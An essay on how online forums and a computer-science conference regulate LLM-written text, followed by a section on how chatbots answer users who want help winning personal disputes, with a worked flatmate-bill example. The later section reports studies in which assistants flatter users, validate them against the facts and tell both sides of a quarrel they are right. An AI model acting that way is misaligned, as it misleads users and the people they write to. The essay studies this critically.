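Since July 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, has run posts through the AI detector Pangram and labelled them "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or left them unlabelled. Writers can check the label while drafting and dispute it with the moderators. The moderators rejected a ban because some writers find LLMs very helpful. They also didn't want to rely on readers' votes alone, because some AI-written posts look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

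Wikipedia restricts LLM use more strictly in articles than in the discussions where editors argue about them. According to its page on large language models, editors may not use an LLM to generate or rewrite an article, except for translation and basic copyediting of their own work. The page strongly discourages using an LLM to write discussion comments "in a non-transparent way", and "obviously-generated comments may be hidden".

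The table applies these rules to three ways of using a chatbot.

| Community | It fixes the poster's grammar | It drafts a text, which the poster checks | The poster puts its argument in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | Banned | Banned | Not mentioned |
| LessWrong | Fine if the edits are light | Needs a labelled block | Fine |
| EA Forum | Fine, but the detector may add a label | Fine, but the detector will probably add a label | Fine, and probably no label |
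| Wikipedia discussions | Not mentioned | Discouraged unless the poster is open about it | Not mentioned |

The last column has the fewest restrictions, even though it contains the most outsourced reasoning. The rules make more sense as a way to protect something other than independent thought, and LessWrong's moderators have explained what they want to protect.

### The argument from testimony

They drew on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT. Its argument has four steps:

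1. When people share words, they care about the words, but they care at least as much about the thinking that produced them.
2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore can't do the job that human text does in communication.
4. So people shouldn't share LLM text as though someone had written it, and it is unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT argues that a writer's thinking matters to readers even when two people publish exactly the same text, because readers keep track of how often each writer has been right, and about what. They also ask for examples and definitions, and ask which possibilities the writer considered and dropped.

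Tracing a claim to its source helps show whether the people repeating it are independent witnesses. Suppose Carol and Bob each tell David that Alice is dishonest. David seems to have two witnesses, but he has only one if Carol and Bob both relied on Eve. Chatbots make it easy to count one source as several. Ten people who post the same chatbot's claim look like ten witnesses, and perhaps none of them knows where the claim came from.

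Step 1 is more convincing for some texts than for others. A report that a culvert floods is worth little unless somebody saw it flood, but a good question or a proof that readers can check line by line loses almost nothing if its author is unknown. TsviBT replies that readers can't easily verify most of what they hear from one another, which is certainly true of most disputes.

The conclusion doesn't depend on step 2, which people could argue about for years. The argument in the LessWrong announcement relies only on someone else having produced the text. TsviBT likewise holds that even if LLMs have minds, what they write isn't the testimony of the person who posts it. Both arguments treat a chatbot like a ghostwriter.

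People can adopt a ghostwriter's words. In English courts, lawyers often draft a witness's statement, though the rules ask for the witness's own words where practicable. The statement becomes the witness's evidence because the witness signs it as true and can face questions about it. If adoption is what matters, a person can turn a chatbot's text into testimony by understanding it, believing it and remaining available to defend it.

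The fourth step doesn't justify a ban either, because it is an objection only to passing off LLM text as one's own, and a labelled block doesn't do that. TsviBT argues separately against posting LLM text at all. If the text contains surprising claims that the poster hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to post it, and if they have investigated them, they could write something better. If nothing in it is surprising, there's no reason to post it.

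The second claim is the weakest, because someone can investigate a subject thoroughly and still write badly. The third doesn't account for obvious objections that nobody has yet raised. For example, a planning officer needs to hear that a new road will be noisy, even though that is obvious.

### The author who stands by every sentence

One commenter on LessWrong's announcement suggested that authors should be able to declare "I stand by the content of this piece" as firmly as if they had written it. On the adoption view, that should be enough. A moderator said they used roughly this standard themselves but didn't trust other people to apply it. New users submit posts with such declarations every day, and many of the posts are slop. Established users also misjudge their own texts, though less often.

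The writing experiments give the moderators some support. People often didn't notice an assistant's influence and accepted paragraphs that made them seem more extreme than their own writing did, so someone can sincerely stand by sentences that don't quite express their view.

TsviBT offers a better criterion than sincerity. Reading a text carefully helps make it true only if the reader would change it on finding something wrong. TsviBT thinks that in practice such a reader will change an LLM's draft a lot. The objection becomes weaker the more they change.

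This seems right, but an author who checks a draft for an hour and finds nothing to correct has met the criterion with a post that looks exactly like one nobody checked. LessWrong's moderators offer to look at such posts before publication and waive the block, which works for a few authors a week but wouldn't work on a site the size of Reddit.

### The person who dictates

The AI researcher Neel Nanda often dictates a full draft, then gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his writing and asks it to preserve his voice. He edits the result until he is happy with it. By his reading, the LessWrong policy would have required him to label several of his popular posts as LLM content. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

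The moderators told him his posts were fine. They hadn't considered transcription when they wrote the policy, and they regard it as a different use. They also don't mind an LLM suggesting that a section should move. They consider editing heavy when the LLM rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs.

That distinction fits the argument from testimony well, since a person who talks for half an hour has supplied the thinking. The meaning of "cleaning up" a recording is less clear. Another commenter asked whether it meant removing the "um"s or something more extensive, and the answers ranged from removing stutters to rewording clumsy passages. A speaker who trails off mid-argument may get back a transcript in which the argument is complete.

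The moderators also reassured Nanda that his posts scored 0.0 on their detector, though this mainly shows that the finished prose didn't resemble a chatbot's.

### The second-language writer

A comment that a Portuguese engineer writes in Portuguese and has an LLM translate is still her own, just as a witness's evidence is still the witness's when the jury hears it through an interpreter. Hacker News's rule makes no exception for such translations. Wikipedia allows LLM translation in articles, and LessWrong allows light LLM edits. The EA Forum's moderators recommend having an LLM point out grammatical problems for the writer to correct, though they also accept a full LLM redraft if the writer discloses it.

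Supporters of strict rules often say they would prefer the rough original. TsviBT values even text that is literally wrong if it comes from someone struggling to express something true, because a reader may be able to work out what they meant. Readers in general may be less generous. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help greatly raised the odds of a writer seeming educated or a native speaker, which suggests that readers judge unaided writers less favorably because of their English. A ban on AI editing leaves some people with a disadvantage that native speakers don't have.

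However, the engineer is the person least able to check the result. Abdulhai and colleagues found that even a grammar edit can reverse a premise, and someone with basic English might miss a reversal that a fluent reader would probably notice. Posting the original below the translation would help, because anyone who doubts a sentence can compare the two.

### Judging the argument or its source

*Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a response to the Hacker News rule, argues that dismissing an insightful comment because AI helped write it is a genetic fallacy, the error of judging an argument by its origin. It also argues that people already get help from search engines, spell-checkers and friends who proofread, so drawing the line at AI editing is arbitrary.

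This is correct as a point about logic. If an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, the argument is sound whether a professor or ChatGPT produced it. Pointing out that an AI wrote it therefore doesn't refute it.

Readers have to decide what to read before they can judge it. Suppose someone has time to read 20 comments from a long thread. Half the comments are AI-written, and 40% of the human comments are worth reading, compared with 20% of the AI ones. (These numbers are invented.) Reading at random gets them six good comments on average, and reading only the human ones gets them eight. They will miss some good AI comments, but they couldn't have read the whole thread anyway. Skipping the AI comments isn't a fallacy, because the reader hasn't concluded that they are wrong.

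Saving readers' time is a reason to filter AI text only while it is worse on average than human text, or while people post much more of it than anyone wants. If 60% of AI comments were worth reading, and a smaller share of human ones, a reader trying to save time should skip the human comments instead.

Accountability is a reason for these rules even when the AI's output is good. A person who asserts something in public risks some of their reputation, because others can trust them less if it turns out to be false. TsviBT objects to posters who try to avoid this by later blaming the mistake on the LLM. Even if an AI system were right 95% of the time, readers would have nobody to hold responsible for the other 5% unless the poster accepted responsibility for everything.

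A LessWrong moderator who disagreed with parts of the new policy was more concerned with another kind of vouching. The moderator argued that a person who posts a statement implies that it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, whether or not it is their own opinion. This reasoning covers cases that the argument from testimony fits poorly, such as a list of possible objections that nobody claims to believe, because a poster who hasn't read the list can't honestly recommend it.

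These reasons do not justify every rule. A person can vouch for a comment and answer for it after a chatbot has corrected the grammar, so concerns about readers' time and accountability give little support to the ban on light editing. The best argument for that ban is its simplicity. A forum that permits some AI editing has to decide how much, and its moderators then have to argue with users about the limit.

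### What disclosure costs the writer

The EA Forum had problems with disclosure, which it tried before switching to automatic labels. Disclosure seems like a fair compromise because readers can make up their own minds, but some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures. Others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming that they had substantially edited it and endorsed the result. Readers complained about having to get through these notes at the top of so many posts.

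The dishonest notes are the more serious problem. A statement like "I have checked this and stand by it" is informative only if people who haven't checked are unwilling to make it. Typing it takes no effort, and a chatbot can supply the wording.

Honest writers also have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their AI use were trusted less than people who didn't. On LessWrong, Nanda expected to treat labelled blocks as probable slop, and another user said they mostly skip them. If readers treat every label as a warning, the rule puts writers who follow it at a disadvantage to those who don't.

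A label may also do little to make readers more careful about the argument. In another 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. Labeling Vuk and colleagues' discussion bot as AI made no clear difference either.

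These results are compatible, because people can trust a writer less and still find the argument convincing. The participants also had to read the text, whereas on a forum a label may mainly keep people from starting to read.

LessWrong's moderators tried to avoid this by making their blocks unobtrusive, mainly with a change of font. Many users then couldn't tell where a block ended, and one thought at first that the announcement broke its own rule. The moderators want curious readers to be able to find out who wrote a passage, while some readers want to know all the time. It is hard to design a label that is prominent enough for those readers but doesn't put everyone off.

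One user proposed labelling the human-written sections instead, which would feel less like a punishment. But dishonest writers could also claim that label, and would have more reason to.

### Enforcing the rules

Automatic labels avoid the problem of dishonest notes because they don't rely on the writer, but the detector can make mistakes. The EA Forum's moderators found Pangram remarkably accurate when they used it to check disclosures, but they have set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. This is sensible because detectors are least accurate on mixed text, and "Partly AI-written" is probably the label most likely to be wrong. A mistaken label also does less harm than a mistaken rejection, because people can still read the post.

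LessWrong automatically rejects any post whose text outside the labelled blocks scores above a threshold on its detector. This now includes posts by most established users. The moderators plan to lower the threshold, which will catch more AI text and more human text, and the announcement gives no error rate for either. People decide the borderline cases. The policy depends on whether an LLM has "substantially" edited a text, and a footnote defines the word with "We'll know it when we see it."

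Rules against AI-written arguments may not work, because people miss AI text, as they did in the Zurich experiment, and also suspect it where there is none. Wikipedia at least allows for this by letting editors hide only the obvious cases.

All of these rules work best against people who paste chatbot text without reading it, because most obvious cases come from careless users. That may be enough to make the rules worthwhile, since unread text wastes the most time. They are much less effective against people who want to deceive, and they can't stop someone from taking a chatbot's argument and writing it in their own words.

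LessWrong's moderators featured a post about solar storms whose author had used LLMs in the research. A commenter later reported that an expert had found the plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post then conceded that it probably contained more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought that its central point held up and that most complaints about the LLM research were misdirected. Under the new policy, a post like this needs no label as long as a person wrote the words. One user proposed judging posts instead by whether the author can defend each claim without using an LLM.

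### Testing whether the author understands

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted something close to that standard for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* allows authors and reviewers to use LLMs, but requires every paper to come with a video in which an author explains it. The organisers worry that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone cares about them.

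Mathematics ought to be the best case for judging content alone, because a correct proof is correct whoever found it. The organisers don't dispute this, but they want the video because researchers also come to a conference to learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions about a result is little use to the audience. The same reason applies to any forum whose members want discussion as well as good arguments.

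The STOC call for papers requires all authors to be human and to take full responsibility for the submission. They must disclose substantive use of AI but need not disclose minor copyediting. The organisers also suggest that every paper include a paragraph on AI methods, even if the authors used none. If every paper has one, disclosing AI use should seem less like admitting wrongdoing.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20–30 minute video in which an author, visible on screen, covers the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and editing, but not to present. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

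Because nobody can interrupt a recording, an author could memorise a chatbot's script, like the two actors in Mercier and Landemore's example who perform other people's deliberation. Preparing a convincing half-hour talk probably teaches most people something about the proof, so even this cheating would partly serve the test's purpose. The larger risk is to authors who understand their work but speak poor English or freeze on camera. The organisers won't judge production quality, and authors can request an exception.

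Testing understanding also takes a lot of time. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026, despite a new limit of five per author. At 25 minutes each, the videos would run to nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if one of them watches every talk. It is reasonable to ask for a video with a paper that took months to write, but no forum could ask for one from people posting comments.

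A quick way to check whether someone understands their own post is to ask a follow-up question, such as "What would change your mind about your second point?" Someone who does can usually answer, but in a written exchange the poster can also paste the question into the chatbot, as the Godot client did for a whole day. Colleagues can avoid this problem by talking on the phone, but strangers on a forum rarely can, so their moderators have to try to judge the thinking from the prose.

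## How an assistant should respond when asked to win a dispute

Forum moderators see an argument only after somebody has posted it. A chatbot is involved earlier, when the user has a grievance and perhaps a bad argument for it, so its developer can train it to question a weak premise or to ask what the user thinks before it writes anything. This matters most in private quarrels, where there are no moderators or bystanders and the chatbot gets only one side's account.

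Such quarrels make up a small share of what people bring to chatbots, but still a very large number of messages. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. By that summer people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, which puts this category at roughly 340 million a week. Many of those messages had nothing to do with quarrels, but the category may also miss some that did, since a request for help wording a text to a flatmate could easily have been classified as writing.

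### Hearing one side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with one that was less inclined to side with its user. One experiment used a hypothetical chat about a conflict, and in the other, people chatted live about a conflict from their own lives. Participants who used the sycophantic assistant were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. They also trusted the assistant more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again.

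An assistant can leave someone less interested in making up after a dispute without saying anything false. When Cheng and colleagues looked for a reason, they found that the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Spending ten minutes discussing only one's own feelings may well have this effect.

Some people have good reason not to apologise, so being less willing to reconcile isn't always a mistake. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, and the effect was much smaller when the conflict was real. But the assistant encouraged users without any way of knowing which of them were in the right.

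A more direct test is to give a model each side's account of the same quarrel, one at a time. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions, and also measured how often it accepted a user's assumptions without question and how well it stuck to correct answers when a user kept challenging them.

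| Instructions to the model | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of a quarrel | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 20.3% | 19.4% | 81.9% |
| None | 50.5% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 58.8% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Agree and validate, even against the facts | 71.6% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

Without special instructions, the model told both sides in about a quarter of the quarrels that they had done nothing wrong. Both answers can be right, because in some quarrels nobody behaves badly. But two flatmates who consult the same chatbot separately may both become more certain that they are right.

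Telling the model to be accurate cut its acceptance of users' framing by more than half, but cut the number of cases in which it cleared both sides by only about a fifth. In some of the remaining cases, nobody may have been at fault. In others, each side's account may have been convincing on its own, and telling the model to be objective would not fix that.

### What users think of a franker assistant

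Naveed and Fain then had people use the four versions. In the first of two studies, 200 people discussed content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified model. People also found it less respectful, although it had been instructed to be respectful. These results are awkward for developers because truthfulness was the value people most often mentioned wanting in AI in an international survey by Coelho and Hale, which Naveed and Fain cite.

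Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the unmodified model, perhaps because that model was already agreeable enough. A developer could therefore make an assistant less sycophantic than these two versions without losing approval, but might lose users by going as far as the accuracy-first version.

It is less clear whether the franker, accuracy-first version of the assistant improved people's thinking. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the unmodified one. Losing confidence is an improvement only for people who started out overconfident, and nobody knows how many did.

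In the second study, 198 people wrote two complaints, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each complaint, got feedback from the assistant and revised the draft themselves. The average draft improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, whichever version of the assistant gave the feedback. An LLM graded the drafts with a rubric for an English exam, so the scores would have reflected clumsy sentences more readily than unfair accusations.

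In another of their tests, when a user said "I wrote" a piece of work, the unmodified model's feedback was more positive than its neutral feedback in 79.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. When the user said "I really like" it, the figure was 94.7%. This suggests that someone who wants to know whether an angry message is reasonable would do better to paste it in without saying who wrote it or whether they like it.

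### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out OpenAI's intentions for its models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates since the October 2025 version, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which people in a quarrel often supply. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long document that the company uses in training.

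| Subject | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided writing | Generally provide it on request, from any point on the spectrum of opinion | Provide it, perhaps with a caveat, which users can turn off |
| Lying | By default, don't mislead users or third parties, but explicit instructions can override this | Basically never lie to or deceive anyone in the conversation, even to be kind |
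| Contested issues | By default, describe significant views fairly and take no side on moral questions | By default, give balanced information and no unsolicited political opinions |
| The user's own thinking | Never steer users towards an agenda of the assistant's own | Encourage independent thinking, and avoid excessive dependence or making everyone's views alike |
| The other party | Protected by the default against misleading third parties | In a negotiation, be honest and considerate towards them without representing their interests |

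OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to write persuasively for views the models may not share. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, and a model that refuses because the limit might harm cities breaks the rules. Askell and colleagues explain that such writing isn't lying because its assertions are performative rather than sincere. When a user asks Claude for a persuasive essay, both know that the essay isn't a direct expression of Claude's own views.

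This works well for an essay that only the user reads. But if the user sends the text to a flatmate, the flatmate was not part of the conversation with Claude and will take it as sincere. Askell and colleagues say their honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts. The rules on avoiding harm govern whether it should help a user mislead somebody else. Under those rules, Claude should behave like a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect others.

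As a result, the same false sentence can fall under different rules depending on who sends it. If Claude is negotiating with the flatmate directly, it must not write that the user was away for 20 days when it knows the user was away for 10. If it drafts the sentence for the user to send, it has to weigh how much harm the lie would do, and many people would say a lie about a household bill does very little. OpenAI's rule covers third parties more clearly, but a user can override it by explicitly asking for a lie. Using the result to mislead people may still break the company's usage policies.

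Neither company's passage on persuasive writing covers the recipient of the text or instructs the assistant to ask for the user's own reasons before supplying others. Anthropic comes closer on the second point because it says Claude should help to avoid the homogenization of views. Forty residents sending a planning officer identical letters about a road would be an example of such homogenization, but the aim is too general to determine how a model should respond when one of them asks for a letter.

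Both companies also acknowledge that these are statements of intent. OpenAI tells its models not to change their stance just to agree with a user, but in Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time. A neutral model would have agreed about 50% of the time.

### A bill for £180

Suppose three flatmates share a bill of £180. One of them was away for 10 of the 30 days and asks a chatbot for a crushing message saying that their own share is only £30.

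An equal split would be £60 each. If they split the bill by days present, the user was home for 20 days and the others for 30 each, a total of 80, so the user would owe £180 × 20/80 = £45 and the others £67.50 each. Dividing each day's £6 among whoever was home is better for the user, who would owe £40. But that method assumes the flat cost as much to run with two people as with three, which would mean the user's absence saved no money. None of these methods gives £30.

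The flatmates' best reply is that some charges don't fall when a person goes away. If F pounds of the bill are fixed, and the flatmates split that part equally and the rest by days present, then

user's share = F/3 + (180 − F)/4 = 45 + F/12

If £60 of the bill is for broadband and standing charges, the user owes £50. If the whole bill is fixed, they owe £60. With this method, they never owe less than £45.

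The chatbot could write the message arguing for £30. A low opening offer is not dishonest, and the user is entitled to the opinion "I think £30 is fair." But a crushing message needs a reason, and the chatbot would have to invent one or resort to complaints about the washing-up. The flatmates can check the figure against the same bill. Once they find that the £30 has no basis, they will probably also dismiss the case for £45, which the user could have defended.

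Refusing would be worse for nearly everyone. The user would still believe they were right about the £30 and could write an angrier message without help, so the flatmates would gain nothing. Askell and colleagues warn that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and they say Claude should avoid lecturing users who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

A third option is to write the strongest accurate case: "I was home for 20 of the 80 days we spent here between us, so my share is £45. I'll send it tonight." This is firm without being rude, and anyone who disagrees has to explain what is wrong with splitting the bill by days. The chatbot should also tell the user why the figure has changed. Quietly replacing £30 with £45 would be doing a weaker version of the task without admitting it, which Anthropic also lists as something to avoid.

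Finally, the chatbot could coach the user. It might ask what the bill covers and whether the flat has handled an absence before, then give the flatmates' reply about fixed charges. The user may remember that everyone paid equally when one of the others was away last summer. No chatbot could have supplied that fact, which matters more than any of the arithmetic. However, someone who wanted a two-line text gets a tutorial, and may go back to the assistant that just writes the message.

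The best response is probably the third with a little of the fourth. The chatbot writes the message for £45 and adds one sentence saying that no ordinary way of splitting the bill gives £30 and another warning that the flatmates may bring up fixed charges. This takes the user a few seconds to read. If they still want to ask for £30, the chatbot can write it as an offer, but it shouldn't make up a calculation to support it.

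### Loyalty to the user and fairness to everyone else

The flatmate case is easy because the accurate message is also the one most likely to work. A small change to the case would make these two different messages. Suppose £120 of the bill is for broadband, so the user's share is £55, and only the user has seen the details. The others propose £45, and the user asks for a quick, friendly reply accepting it. "£45 is fine with me" contains no lie, but the other two would together pay £10 more than they owe.

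A loyal advocate would write the reply and say nothing more. One argument for this is that the decision belongs to the user, and few people want a software company to settle their household disputes. OpenAI makes a more general version of this argument in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

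The assistant also knows very little about the dispute. Perhaps the user has paid for everyone's cleaning supplies all year, or has always given in before and has finally decided not to. An assistant that tries to be fair to people it has never heard from could easily end up siding with the more demanding flatmate. People who find it hard to stand up for themselves have the most to gain from a loyal assistant, and they may be the first to give up if it starts to argue the other side. The other flatmates can also ask their own chatbot.

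However, an assistant's role differs from a lawyer's because a court has an opposing advocate and a judge, and a dispute between flatmates has neither. The experiments in which AI debates improved people's judgement depended on someone hearing both sides. Each flatmate mostly hears their own side, from an assistant that often tells both of them they are right.

A chatbot also answers the same request many times. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message and choose the best way to answer all of them. Of a thousand people who ask for a crushing message to a flatmate, some are being exploited, some are exploiting the flatmate, and most are probably just annoyed. The accurate message with a warning about the likely reply serves the exploited and the annoyed well, and is less useful to the exploiters. The £30 message mainly helps people who are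 in the wrong.

The user's own interests are a further reason for restraint. The user has to live with the flatmates, and winning £15 may not be worth a month of silence. This is a reason to give the user better advice, but a friend loyal only to the user would give the same advice, so it doesn't show that the assistant owes the flatmates anything.

The assistant probably owes the other party fairly little. It shouldn't deceive them, but it doesn't have to tell them the arguments for their own side. It owes the user more, including facts they would rather not hear. In the broadband case, it should tell the user that their share comes to £55, then write the acceptance if they still want it. It shouldn't add that the bill was all electricity. This approach is close to Anthropic's rule for negotiations, but applies the same standard to drafts as to messages the assistant itself sends.

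This lets the user keep £10 that isn't theirs, but they now have to do so knowingly. The alternative is an assistant that reports its users to their flatmates, and people would soon stop confiding in it.

### How the setting changes the answer

In debate practice, the assistant can be as one-sided as the user likes. Everyone knows the speeches are an exercise, and Anthropic lists debate practice as a case where a service can turn off the default of balanced perspectives. The assistant could even argue for £30, so that the user can practise defending a weak position. If the user wants to improve, the assistant should have them answer objections themselves instead of writing their replies.

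Readers on a forum will take a post as the user's own view, and some will reply. The assistant should therefore start from the reasons the user already has and make no more claims than the user can defend. This makes the post somewhat less persuasive, since longer lists of claims tend to persuade more people. The assistant also has to follow the forum's rules, which on Hacker News means it should decline to write the comment and offer to discuss the subject instead.

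A formal complaint can be openly one-sided because the council or company will give its own account. Accuracy about dates and laws matters more here, and so do the personal details that a chatbot tends to edit out. The officer handling it also needs to know what the person wants done. If the complaint has no chance, the assistant should tell the person.

An assistant should write the least when the dispute is within a family. If a man asks for a message proving that his sister was wrong about their mother's care, the assistant has heard only his side, and the two will still be siblings after the argument ends. The assistant should ask him what his sister would say, and it might suggest that he phone her. OpenAI's guidance includes a similar example, in which a user wants to stop talking to all their friends because the friends never understand. It recommends that the assistant sympathise,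 then ask whether the user has thought about telling their friends how they feel.

Some people, however, ask for a firm message to a relative or partner because they are trying to get away from someone who threatens or controls them. Asking them to consider that person's point of view could harm them, and so could repairing the relationship. Cheng and colleagues' measure would count their reluctance to repair it as a bad result. An assistant that hears only one side can't always recognise these cases, so it should raise the other person's perspective as a question and accept the user's answer.

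### Tests of possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to flatter less. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of this, as did Naveed and Fain, and in both cases people liked the franker assistant less.

That dislike may come more from the assistant's manner than from its disagreement. Naveed and Fain changed both at once. They instructed the accuracy-first version to point out problems in the user's reasoning, and the gentler of the two sycophantic versions to acknowledge the user's perspective before raising any concern. An assistant could do both. It might say that it is annoying to pay for ten days of heating you didn't use, and then that the share comes to £45. If people rate that answer as highly as flattery, developers would have little need to choose between honesty and popularity.

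Warnings look less promising, since they didn't stop the biased autocomplete from shifting people's opinions. A label saying an argument is one-sided would probably do no better, and a user who asked for such an argument already knows it is one-sided.

There is better evidence for asking people for their own reasons first, from the self-reflection chatbot study and Wong and Qiu's experiment with ChatGPT. But people in the first study were preparing for a civil discussion with strangers, and those in the second were solving creative problems. Someone angry with a flatmate may be less willing to answer questions for seven minutes.

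Seeing the opposing case has helped people judge a dispute between others, as in the experiment on claims about COVID-19. People in a dispute of their own are more likely to try to rebut it, as supporters and opponents of the death penalty did with studies they disliked. The warning about fixed charges might therefore lead the user to offer £50, or only to prepare a better defence of £45.

Researchers could test how an assistant should respond by recruiting pairs of people with a real dispute over money or chores and randomly varying what their assistants do. Some assistants would write whatever the user asked for, some would add the other side's best reply, and some would first ask for the user's reasons. The researchers should then question both the user and the person who received the messages, and ask them again a month later whether any agreement had held.
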